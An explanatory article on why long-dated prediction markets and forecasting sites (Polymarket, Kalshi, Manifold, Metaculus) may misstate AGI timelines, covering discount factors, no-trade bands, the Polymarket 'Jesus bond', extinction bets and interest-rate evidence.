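# How discounting distorts long-dated prediction markets on the arrival of AGI

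## Where do market forecasts of AGI come from, and what do they pay?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade claims about future events, and the price of a claim serves as a forecast. Several exchanges carry claims on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Journalists and researchers often quote the prices as probabilities that AGI will arrive by some year. But many of those years are far off. A trader pays today and collects, if at all, at the end, and the wait can make the price differ from what traders believe. The size of the gap depends on what a forecaster puts in, what comes back and when, all of which vary among the main sites.

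### How a yes-or-no contract works

Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, lists a contract on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will announce by 31 December 2026 that it has achieved AGI. If it does, each YES share pays $1 and each NO share pays nothing. Otherwise, the payouts are reversed.

Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a log of trades from about May 2026, records one account buying 56.17 YES shares at 11 cents each while another bought 56.17 NO shares at 89 cents. The YES buyer put up $6.18 and the NO buyer about $50, for a total of roughly $56, or a dollar for each pair of shares. The platform holds both payments as collateral until resolution, the official decision on the outcome, and then pays the whole sum to the winning side, so no bookmaker has to fund the payout.

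A winning Yes buyer may be paid sooner than a winning No buyer. An announcement in August would decide the contract in August, whereas nobody can establish that OpenAI made no announcement until the year is over. According to Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, traders can sell at any time before resolution, to take a profit or limit a loss. A sale frees the seller's money, usually because a new buyer's money replaces it.

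People usually read a price of 30 cents for a YES share as a probability of 30% because trading moves the price toward what traders believe. If a trader thinks the true chance is 40%, the share is worth 40 cents to them on average, so buying it brings an expected gain of 10 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% would rather buy a NO share for 70 cents, because it is worth 80 cents to them. Each purchase moves the price toward the buyer's belief, until nobody with money to spare sees a profit worth taking. The price at that point is a compromise among the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each trader was willing to stake.

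That argument treats a dollar in several years' time as equal to a dollar now. A trader who locks money in a bet gives up the return it could have earned elsewhere, and economists call this forgone return the opportunity cost. The discount factor expresses the same idea as today's value of $1 paid after *T* years, when money elsewhere earns an annual return *r*:

D = 1 / (1 + r)^T

At a return of 5% and a wait of four years, D is 1/1.05⁴, or about 0.82, so a guaranteed dollar four years away is worth about 82 cents today. A trader who spends 30 cents on a YES share gives up about 6.5 cents in interest, because the same money in a savings account at 5% would grow to about 36.5 cents over the four years.

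### What each site takes and what it pays

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, works much like Polymarket in that traders put in dollars and a correct share pays $1 at resolution. Early in 2026 Octagon AI, a research service, listed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 48 cents for YES and 57 cents for NO, or $1.05 for the pair. The extra five cents is the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Because of this gap, the 43% probability implied by the NO price is as fair a headline figure as the 48% implied by the YES price. For the versions of the contract ending before 2027 and before 2028, the pair cost $1.01.

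Manifold uses mana, a play money that users can't convert to cash, instead of dollars. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, new users start with 1,000 free mana and can buy more, and each correct share pays one mana at resolution. Prices work as they do on the cash exchanges, and users can likewise sell early. The site also lends mana against open bets. Good forecasters earn more mana to bet with and standing among other users. Anyone can create a market, and its creator normally decides the outcome, although moderators overrule creators in exceptional cases.

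Metaculus, which commentators often quote alongside the markets, is a forecasting site rather than a market. Forecasters stake nothing, so they have no money locked up. They enter a probability, or spread probability over a range of dates, and can revise their entries for free. The site combines these entries into a community prediction that gives more weight to recent ones. After a question resolves, the site awards points, giving more to forecasters who had assigned a high probability to what happened. Outside prize tournaments, the points have no cash value. Forecasters can also wait a very long time for their scores. For example, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled to resolve on 24 December 2199.

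| Site | What a forecaster puts in | What a correct forecast earns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Polymarket | Dollars or a dollar equivalent | $1 a share | At resolution, or the market price on an earlier sale |
| Manifold | Mana | 1 mana a share | At resolution, or the market price on an earlier sale |
| Metaculus | Time and thought | Points | After resolution |

### The AGI questions and their tests

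The large sites each feature a different question about AGI. On the real-money exchanges, contracts depend on what a company announces. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that relays Kalshi's contracts, reproduces the rules. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* depends on whether OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source that counts. The rules for *When will any company achieve AGI?* require more explicit wording. The company must state outright that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" do not qualify. They also bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, which excludes the laboratory staff who would know first.

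Polymarket's contract also depends on an announcement by OpenAI or its official representative. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, the exchange settles the contract through UMA's "optimistic oracle". An approved account proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone disputes it. If a dispute is escalated, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on it.

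In Manifold's best-known series, traders bet on whether AGI will exist before each of many successive years. Under the description of *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, someone must have publicly announced a system that can reason, plan, learn quickly, learn from experience and in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. The series' creator later deleted their account, leaving nobody to interpret those words. Moderators and traders then argued over a replacement test. Proposals included a long, adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell the AI from real people in conversation, and a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could use in place of a remote employee. Some traders thought the Turing test worthless, and one objected that a remote worker might do its job without learning from experience. The moderator collecting the arguments disclosed a heavy bet on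 NO. Prices in this series therefore depend partly on traders' guesses about who will eventually judge the question, as well as on their expectations about AI.

A separate market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, uses a high-quality adversarial Turing test from the start and supplies the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page.

The Metaculus question on "general AI" has the most exact criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, direct a robot to assemble a model car, average 90% on a broad academic exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. A companion question on "weakly general AI" omits the robot task and sets easier ones, including a text-only Turing test and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market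 that uses the harder question's criteria.

| Site | Event | Latest available value | Date of value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Spring 2026 | Solflare |
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | About June 2026 | Solflare |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 | About 3 June 2026 | ClearMarket |
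| Manifold | AI passes a high-quality Turing test | Expected year 2046 | May 2026 | Manifold |
| Manifold | General AI, Metaculus criteria | Expected year 2036 | April 2026 | Manifold |
| Metaculus | General AI | Median February 2033; middle half of the forecast March 2029 to June 2041 | About June 2026 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median 23 June 2028; middle half of the forecast November 2026 to March 2032 | About June 2026 | Metaculus |

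The contracts that have ended were short, and they ended in favour of NO. Polycoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* records that Polymarket's 2024 version resolved NO on 31 December 2024 after $907,000 of trading. The three most profitable accounts all backed NO and held their positions for 59 to 87 days of the year-long contract. The 2025 version drew $358,000, and its last trades, listed in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, priced NO at 99.9 cents. Manifold's price for AGI before 2026 had fallen to 1.1% by late 2025. Both Metaculus questions were still open in June 2026.

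### Why the sites disagree

Announcing AGI and building it are separate events. OpenAI could declare AGI for commercial reasons while most researchers disagreed, or build it without saying so, or another company could build it first. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026, while Manifold traders thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These forecasts don't conflict, because the first is about an announcement by OpenAI and the second is about the arrival of AGI.

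The wording of a Kalshi contract can affect its price a lot. Traders paid 44 cents for a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2029, and 71 cents for one on any company announcing it by then. The two prices are some weeks apart, but the currency, the exchange and the wait for the payout are the same, so most of the 27-point difference must come from the number of companies that could trigger a YES.

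An older comparison can be read the same way. In February 2025 Manifold's price for AGI before 2028 was 47%, which placed the even-odds date around the start of 2028, while the Metaculus median fell around the middle of 2030. Manifold's test, unlike Metaculus's, didn't involve a robot, so anyone who expected robotics to lag behind software had reason to give Metaculus the later date, whatever they thought about interest rates. The Metaculus median has since moved later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026.

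Sites can also disagree when the test is the same. In a public wager on the website Long Bets, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a specified Turing test by 2029. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed 85% in September 2025. Two months later, a related-questions list in Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed 52% for the same test and deadline. Wording cannot explain this 33-point gap. The return on cash cannot directly explain it either, because neither site pays cash, although Manifold traders do tie up mana they could use for other bets. The two sites also have different forecasters and reward them differently.

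Metaculus and Manifold dates are not directly comparable, because Metaculus reports a median, the date with half the probability on either side, whereas Manifold's date markets report an expected year, which is an average. A small chance of a very late arrival delays the average much more than the median. This could account for some of the three years between the Metaculus median of 2033 and the 2036 on Manifold's copy of the question, a market with only 23 traders. Some Manifold figures are also unstable. The expected year in Manifold's *AGI When?* was 2036 in about March 2026 and 2046 two months later. AI was advancing quickly that spring, so the ten-year delay is a poor guide to what well-informed people had learned in the meantime. For the same kind of test, the date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029 in October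 2025.

### OpenAI's "AGI era"

The announcement contracts came close to a real test on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the release the beginning of the AGI era. When reporters asked whether this model could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model."

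The remark seems to count as a NO under the wording of Kalshi's any-company contract, because speaking of the start of an era, or saying that a model "might" be the one, does not state that the company has achieved AGI. The shorter OpenAI contract is more open to argument because it does not list the phrases that don't qualify. There is no sign that either exchange settled a contract on the remark. It is unclear whether prices jumped that week, and every value in the table of AGI questions dates from before the release.

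The evidence from Metaculus is indirect. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard of public predictions, still listed the weakly general AI forecast as pending on 4 September. In late November, the Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was still filing news about newer OpenAI models as relevant to that forecast. Brockman's words could not have settled the Metaculus question anyway, because it requires an AI system to complete a set of tasks.

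## How does waiting for the payout change the price?

A trader who thinks AGI has a probability *q* of arriving by a deadline values a YES share at *q* dollars if the payout is immediate. If the payout is *T* years away, the share is worth *qD* today, where *D* is the discount factor. Buying YES beats leaving the money elsewhere only if

price of YES < qD

A NO share pays with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worth (1 − *q*)*D* today, and it costs a dollar minus the price of YES. Buying NO is worthwhile only if

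price of YES > 1 − (1 − q)D

The trader does nothing when the price is between these two limits. This range is the no-trade band, and its width is the difference between the limits, 1 − *D*. The width depends on the wait and the interest rate but not on the trader's beliefs.

Suppose the trader believes AGI has a 5% chance of arriving before the market closes and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. For a three-year market, the discount factor *D* is 0.889, so the trader buys YES below 4.4 cents and buys NO only when YES costs more than 15.5 cents. For a nine-year market, the limits are 3.5 and 33.3 cents. A nine-year contract could trade at 30 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 5%, because buying NO would return less than the 4% a year they could earn elsewhere.

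| Wait, at 4% a year | D | Band for a 5% belief | Band for a 40% belief | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.962 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 38.5 to 42.3 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 3 years | 0.889 | 4.4 to 15.5 cents | 35.6 to 46.7 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 9 years | 0.703 | 3.5 to 33.3 cents | 28.1 to 57.8 cents | 29.7 cents |

These figures apply to a trader who holds the bet to the deadline, cares only about the average return and earns no interest from the platform. They are also calculated as if both sides wait equally long, although YES would pay sooner if AGI arrived early.

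### Why prices move toward 50%

The band limits the price to a range but doesn't determine it. If everybody believed the probability of YES was 5%, nobody would trade at any price inside the band, and the quoted price could stay wherever the last trade left it. In practice traders disagree, and the price settles where demand for YES shares equals demand for NO shares. Waiting affects the two sides unequally because they put up different amounts of money.

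At a price of 20 cents, a YES buyer locks up 20 cents and a NO buyer locks up 80. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, studied this difference in the hope of using markets to forecast climate change and other slow events. If YES costs 18 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 20% expects to make two cents on 18, a return of 11%. If YES costs 22 cents, the same trader expects to make two cents by buying NO, but on a stake of 78 cents, which is a return of less than 3%. Over a one-year wait with 4% available elsewhere, only the YES bet is worth making. Traders therefore correct a price that is too low but tolerate one that is too high. Above 50 cents, NO requires the smaller stake, so the bias is toward prices that are too low.

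The band is lopsided. It extends *q*(1 − *D*) below the trader's belief and (1 − *q*)(1 − *D*) above it. For the trader who puts the probability at 5% in a three-year market, it extends about half a cent below and 10.5 cents above.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) models traders who hold different beliefs and each stake a fixed budget. In a small example of this model, beliefs range from 0 to 40%, with most traders near 20% and steadily fewer toward either end. With no wait, demand for YES and NO shares balances when YES costs 25.7 cents, which is above the average belief. This happens because $100 buys about 390 YES shares at that price but only about 135 NO shares, so a minority of optimists can match a majority of pessimists. A three-year wait, discounted at 4% a year, raises the price to 26.4 cents. With a nine-year wait,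 nobody trades at any price, because the most optimistic trader will pay at most 28.1 cents for YES and the most pessimistic won't buy NO until YES costs 29.7 cents.

In this example the wait moves the price by less than a cent, even though the three-year band is 11 cents wide. Most of the pull toward 50% comes from the budgets. Page and Clemen prove that a small amount of discounting pushes the price toward 50% when beliefs cluster around a single peak, as they do here. But if beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 40%, the three-year wait would remove as much demand for YES as for NO and leave the price unchanged.

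Other assumptions give a bigger effect. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) extended Antweiler's model to traders who could also buy stocks, and calculated that an event with a true chance of 5% would trade at about 11 cents two years ahead. However, the bias in Maresca's own simulated markets was under one point.

### What happened on Intrade

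Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 trades from Intrade, an early online exchange. The trades came from 1,787 markets, which ran for 27 to 649 days and covered sport, politics and other events. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts trading at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. If prices were accurate probabilities, those rates would have been 20% and 80%. Both errors are in the direction Page and Clemen predicted, and both were larger when more than 100 days remained.

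But the errors are too big for ordinary interest rates to explain. A NO share bought at 80 cents, when YES stood at 20, returned 5.9% on average. The markets lasted 205 days on average, so that is nearly 11% a year even for someone who bought on the first day. Page and Clemen also tried buying every contract priced above 50 cents and betting against every contract priced below it. In the later half of their data, this earned 9.55% on average, and it took a discount rate of 25% to wipe out the gain. They suggest traders might have demanded returns that high because someone who enjoys betting, or is good at it, would rather bet the same money many times a year than once.

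Two other results fit the model badly. The bias was much stronger in political markets, where contracts at 20 cents paid out only 10.9% of the time, and waiting for the payout doesn't explain why politics would differ from sport. The model also fails at extreme prices. With interest at 5%, nobody should pay more than 95 cents for a contract that has a year or more to run, but people did, and prices very close to 0 or 100 were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suspect that some of these traders were gambling for fun or trying to influence what other people thought.

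Longshots can also be overpriced for reasons unrelated to time. Burgi, Deng and Whelan found the same pattern on Kalshi and could reproduce it by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities. Page and Clemen's comparison of long and short waits is therefore better evidence for discounting than the overall bias is. But traders also know less about more distant events, and the Intrade data can't fully separate the effect of this ignorance from that of impatience.

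### Betting against the Second Coming

Discounting is easier to see when hardly anyone doubts the outcome. In March 2025 Polymarket opened the market "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", and YES was soon trading at about 3 cents. Traders wagered $3.3 million on it over the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

A NO share at 97 cents with nine months to run returned 3.1%, or about 4.1% a year. US Treasury bills paid about the same with less risk, so traders had little reason to buy NO and push YES any lower. Insiders nicknamed the contract the "Jesus bond", according to PBS. For a trader who thinks the chance is zero and can earn 4% elsewhere, the band's upper edge nine months out is 2.9 cents, almost exactly the observed price of YES. By mid-July the edge had fallen to 1.8 cents, and BitPinas, a cryptocurrency news site,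 reported YES at 2%. People who bought NO in the spring, when it was cheapest, earned the 5.5% annual return in Bloomberg's headline.

This explains why NO buyers stopped at 97 cents, but a YES price of zero would also have been inside the band, so it doesn't explain why people kept buying YES. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* reports a theory that Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, published that March and credited to his friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader. On this theory, YES buyers expected NO holders to sell later in the year to free up cash for a more exciting market, which would raise the price of YES. Someone who had bought YES at 3 cents could then sell at 6 and double their money even if Jesus didn't return.

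Neyman had a precedent in the 2024 US election. In late October, Kamala Harris's price on Polymarket to win safe Republican states such as Kentucky was about 0.3%. On election day it jumped to about 1.5%, because people who had bet against her there wanted money for other election bets. In June, the Democrats' price in Kentucky had been 6.5%, when Neyman thought their true chance was nearer 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of about 16% a year to keep their cash free. If he was right about the odds, money on a betting exchange can be worth far more than the bank rate suggests, at least in an election year.

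There are several other explanations for the YES buyers:

- **Liquidity rewards.** Polymarket pays traders to keep standing offers open. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that when a price is below 10 cents or above 90, traders have to make offers on both sides to qualify, so even someone who thinks YES is worthless has a reason to bid for it. Neyman later added that a leading Manifold trader, who knew the biggest YES holders, thought the rewards were part of the story and the cash theory another part.
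- **Wrong resolution.** YES buyers might have been betting that Polymarket would settle the question wrongly. Neyman doubted that this risk was anywhere near 3%, since Polymarket would surely overrule so embarrassing a mistake. Commenters replied that the exchange had just let a market on a Ukrainian minerals deal resolve YES when there was no deal.
- **Jokes.** One user told BitPinas's readers of buying a dollar of YES "for the culture". Neyman thought that some traders had bet too much for a joke, though a few hundred dollars is not an unusual price for one.

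The YES price fell between spring and mid-July, as it should when the wait for the payout gets shorter, so anyone who bought at 3 cents and held was losing money. But the following year's market showed that YES buyers can profit even if nobody believes Jesus will return. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) describes a jump in the price from under 2% to about 4% in February 2026. Gizmodo attributed the jump to a second Polymarket contract, on whether the price in the first would go above 5%. Holders of YES in the second market had a reason to spend money pushing up the price in the first.

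### Measuring the discount

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, turned this kind of market into a measuring instrument. They write the price of a share as

P = E[X] · D

where *X* is the payout, either one dollar or nothing, and E[*X*] is the payout traders expect on average, which is the same number as the probability of winning. If winning is practically certain, E[*X*] is about 1 and the price is simply *D*. A NO share at 96 cents in the Jesus market then reveals what traders charge for the wait. That charge covers more than interest, because a buyer also wants compensation for the risk that the platform fails or that the shares prove hard to sell.

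Gebele and Matthes began with the 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025. They kept markets that ran for at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and dropped any that later reversed sharply. The remaining markets included contracts on whether the Earth is flat and on US inflation reaching 8.1% in 2025. For each length of wait, they took the highest prices, reasoning that those shares carried the least doubt, and converted the gap between the price and a dollar into an annual rate. They used three versions of this method, from a strict one that used only the highest price to a looser one that used the lowest 0.5% of implied rates. The average rates were 3.06%, 4.36% and 6.89%.

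Gebele and Matthes then tested how much of the apparent error in long-dated prices these rates could explain. In 154,298 daily observations from 4,273 markets, all priced at 90 cents or above, favourites paid out more often than their prices implied. The gap grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days of waiting. They divided each price by the estimated *D* and measured again how fast the gap grew. They also repeated the test using rates estimated from four-fifths of the events to adjust prices in the remaining fifth, so that no event affected its own correction.

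| Rates taken from | Average annual rate | Growth in the gap per 100 days | Reduction | Reduction in held-out events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | None | 1.68 cents | None | None |
| Highest price | 3.06% | 0.88 cents | 48% | 56% |
| Lowest 0.1% of rates | 4.36% | 0.67 cents | 60% | 67% |
| Lowest 0.5% of rates | 6.89% | 0.21 cents | 88% | 93% |

After the largest adjustment, the remaining trend was too small to distinguish from zero. But the 88% figure deserves less weight than the 48%. A higher rate makes a bigger correction, and the 6.89% comes partly from cheaper shares, whose lower prices may reflect traders' doubts. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any leftover doubt inflates their rates. They also dropped markets that reversed, which removes some of the favourites that went on to lose and makes the rest look more underpriced than they were.

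Markets with several linked outcomes, which Gebele and Matthes excluded from their main estimate, provide better evidence that waiting causes the discount. In some of these markets, Polymarket lets a trader who holds NO on several outcomes exchange the shares for cash plus YES shares in the remaining outcomes, which frees most of the money before resolution. At most horizons, NO shares in these markets traded closer to a dollar, and closer still when there were more outcomes to combine, as expected if locked money causes the discount.

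For contracts with more than 180 days to run, the interest-rate adjustment reduced the mismatch between prices and actual frequencies by 20%. But it improved overall accuracy, measured by the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts), by only 0.6%. Most of the error came from events that were hard to predict, which no interest-rate adjustment can fix.

### Why a 40% price has no simple correction

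Dividing the price of an AGI contract by *D* does not reliably give the true probability, because the YES and NO shares produce contradictory answers. With three years to run at 4%, a YES share priced at 40 cents gives a 45% chance of AGI. The NO share costs 60 cents, so the same method gives a 67.5% chance of no AGI, and therefore a 32.5% chance of AGI.

Gebele and Matthes's equation can't hold for both sides of a market at once. If traders believed the probability was 40% and discounted both shares, YES would cost 35.6 cents and NO 53.3, or 88.9 cents for the pair. But the pair costs about a dollar, because Polymarket lets a trader who holds both shares exchange them for a dollar immediately. The 11.1-cent difference equals the width of the no-trade band. In the Jesus market, the whole discount appeared as an inflated price for YES, because only NO was a sensible investment. At 40%, both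 sides attract substantial investment, and the equation doesn't determine how to divide the 11.1 cents between them.

The two contradictory answers mark the limits of the beliefs that would keep a trader out of the market, so anyone who puts the chance of AGI between 32.5% and 45% has no reason to bet at 40 cents. With nine years to run, the range widens to between 15% and 57%. The pull toward 50% is a reason to suspect that the average belief is somewhat below 40%, but the pull is weak at a price so close to 50%. The ambiguity hardly matters on short contracts. When Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 12 cents in early June 2026, the same calculation gave a range of 10% to 12.3%.

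Nobody has measured the discount over the waits that matter most for AGI. Only about 8% of the daily prices in Gebele and Matthes's accuracy test came from contracts with more than 180 days left, and the longest Intrade market lasted less than two years. Which of Gebele and Matthes's rates is right matters little over three months, when the lowest gives a band 0.7 cents wide and the highest gives one of 1.6 cents. Over nine years, those bands widen to 24 and 45 cents.

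## What distorts AGI forecasts besides the interest rate?

The calculations so far treat both sides of a bet as waiting equally long, but early payment of YES shifts the no-trade band.

Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI within nine years at 50% and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If YES and NO shares both pay out after nine years, the no-trade band runs from 35 to 65 cents. But suppose the trader expects that AGI, if it comes within the nine years, will come in the third. A YES share is then worth 50 cents discounted over three years, or 44 cents. A NO share still pays out only after nine years, so the band runs from 44 to 65 cents, and its midpoint rises from 50 cents to about 55.

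The NO buyer can't avoid this by selling early. After three years without AGI, everyone in the example may agree that NO will win, but a new buyer who has to wait six more years will pay only 79 cents for a NO share.

### What happens to a series of dates

A series such as Manifold's, with one market for each year, looks like a full forecast of when AGI will arrive. The median is the deadline at which the price passes 50 cents, and the middle half of the forecast lies between the deadlines that trade at 25 and 75 cents.

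Suppose that at the start of 2027 all traders believe AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. They can earn 4% elsewhere, and each price sits in the middle of its band. The last assumption is only for convenience, and it pulls prices toward 50% more strongly than Page and Clemen's model of disagreeing traders did.

| Deadline | Traders' belief | Price if both sides wait for the deadline | Price if YES pays at the end of the year AGI arrives |
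|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10.0% | 11.5 cents | 11.5 cents |
| Before 2029 | 19.0% | 21.3 cents | 21.5 cents |
| Before 2030 | 27.1% | 29.6 cents | 30.2 cents |
| Before 2033 | 46.9% | 47.5 cents | 49.7 cents |
| Before 2036 | 61.3% | 57.9 cents | 62.4 cents |
| Before 2042 | 79.4% | 66.3 cents | 75.9 cents |

When both sides wait, traders' median date can still be inferred from prices, because the middle of the band for a 50% belief is 50 cents however long the wait. But no deadline ever trades above about 67 cents, so nobody could infer the date by which AGI is 75% likely, even though every trader in the example would put it in early 2040.

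When YES pays on arrival, the price passes 50 cents after 6.1 years instead of 6.6, so the median comes about six months too early. The middle half of the forecast runs from 2.4 to 14.4 years, while the traders' own range is 2.7 to 13.2, so the traders look less sure of the date than they are.

In 2021, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten worried about early payment, writing that the time value of money could put "a huge thumb on the scale" in favour of sooner dates. At 4% a year the effect is fairly small, but it would be larger for traders who expect to earn 15% or 20% on other bets.

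### What is a dollar worth after AGI?

A trader also has to ask what the winnings will buy. Let *a* be the value of a dollar in a world with AGI, relative to its value in a world without. Someone who buys YES at a price *p* gains 1 − *p* dollars if AGI arrives and loses *p* dollars if it doesn't. Leaving the wait aside, the bet breaks even when

qa(1 − p) = (1 − q)p

which gives a break-even price of

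p = qa / (qa + 1 − q)

If *a* is 1, this is *q*. But a trader who believes the chance of AGI is 30%, and thinks a dollar will be worth half as much to them afterwards, breaks even at about 18 cents. That 12-cent drop is larger than any shift caused by a three-year wait at 4%, which would give the same trader a band from 27 to 38 cents.

Economists disagree about whether *a* is above or below 1. The case for a low value is that AGI would make people rich, and a rich person gets less from an extra dollar. If AGI doubled a trader's spending, and each dollar then mattered half as much, *a* would be 0.5. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that *a* could be zero if humans went extinct or if the economy became so abundant that people could have whatever they wanted.

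A dollar could be worth more to people after AGI arrives if AGI mainly enriches others. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a household that lives partly on wages and can't buy shares in private AI companies. When the breakthrough comes, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Under the model's assumption about how much people dislike such losses, a dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household as before. Chen uses this to explain why investors pay so much for AI stocks, which insure them against losing their livelihoods.

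A YES share would be more direct insurance. With *a* at 3.2, a trader who believes the chance is 30% would pay up to 58 cents for one. If one in five AGI outcomes were extinction, which would make the insurance useless, the limit would fall to 52 cents. AI agents wrote all of Chen's paper except the preface, in which Chen admits that one of the propositions is wrong as written. The error doesn't affect this arithmetic, but the size of the household's loss is an assumption.

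A quoted price can therefore be higher or lower than the probability traders believe. Kalshi's price of 71 cents for any company announcing AGI before 2030 would fit a belief of 83% if *a* were 0.5, or 55% if *a* were 2. For this contract, *a* is probably close to 1, since a company can announce AGI without changing what a dollar buys. The distortion is worse for contracts that require AI to have transformed the economy.

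### Betting on extinction

If the event is human extinction, *a* is zero, so the break-even price is also zero, however likely the trader thinks extinction is. A YES share is worth buying only if the trader can sell it to someone else for more beforehand.

Traders buying NO shares can't correct the price either. A NO share and a savings account are both useless if humanity goes extinct, so a trader choosing between them needs to compare them only in worlds where humanity survives. NO always pays out in those worlds, so the trader buys it whenever it costs less than the discount factor *D*, whatever their own estimate of the risk. For a market that closes at the start of 2040, with 4% interest available elsewhere, *D* is 0.60 at the start of 2027. YES could then trade at 40 cents, and even someone who thinks extinction impossible would have no reason to buy NO.

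Manifold has many markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity, and users who create or comment on them tend to treat the prices as opinion polls weighted by mana, the site's play money. Someone who buys YES as a warning gives up mana that could have earned a profit elsewhere, even if the warning is right. One user tried to avoid this problem with markets on smaller AI disasters, which would leave most traders alive to collect their winnings.

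A private bet can avoid the problem if the pessimist gets the money first. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes such a bet on the Effective Altruism Forum. Colbourn took the pessimistic side and would have to repay the money later if people were still around. One commenter objected that he could have done better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to a campaign against AI development, and paying back about €15,000 four years later. On that view, the bet is an expensive loan whose terms depend on Colbourn's credit as well as the odds of extinction.

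### Could AGI itself raise interest rates?

Everything said so far takes the interest rate as given. In early 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the rate itself contains a forecast of AGI. They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here *g* is economic growth, *σ* measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time, and *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. *g* is high if people expect AI to make them rich, and *ρ* is high if they expect it to kill them. In either case they have little reason to save, and less saving means higher interest rates.

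With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years, or bond investors were badly wrong and others could make very large profits by betting against them.

They later turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), with better evidence for the link between growth and rates. It uses inflation-linked bonds, surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and surprises in patenting that changed expectations of growth. In all of them, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. The evidence on extinction is thinner and comes mostly from people whose own life expectancy changed, such as Malawians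 who saved more after a new AIDS treatment became available.

Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He thought the rise since the pandemic probably had more to do with central banks fighting inflation. In his view, rates that low are inconsistent with a confident forecast of 30% growth within five or ten years, but nobody can use them to tell whether growth will be 3% or 5%.

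Critics reply that an investor who foresees AGI can't profit from it in time. A bet on rising rates pays off before AGI only if other people also come to expect AGI before it arrives. If they don't, the investor will end up either dead or too rich to need the profit. An asset that pays out only after money stops mattering is worthless to its last holder, so nobody should buy it to resell, however early. An investor who sees this will take more holidays rather than sell bonds, and critics think tens of millions of people would have to cut their saving before rates moved. Low rates would then be evidence only that ordinary savers don't expect AGI.

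This is a good objection to treating the bond market as a panel of experts. It's weaker if money keeps some value after AGI, as many investors in AI companies evidently assume. Some of them have already made money as other people's expectations rose. Someone who expects AGI can also benefit before it arrives by borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now, as Chow and colleagues suggested philanthropists might do. But no lender will lend one far-sighted borrower enough to move the market.

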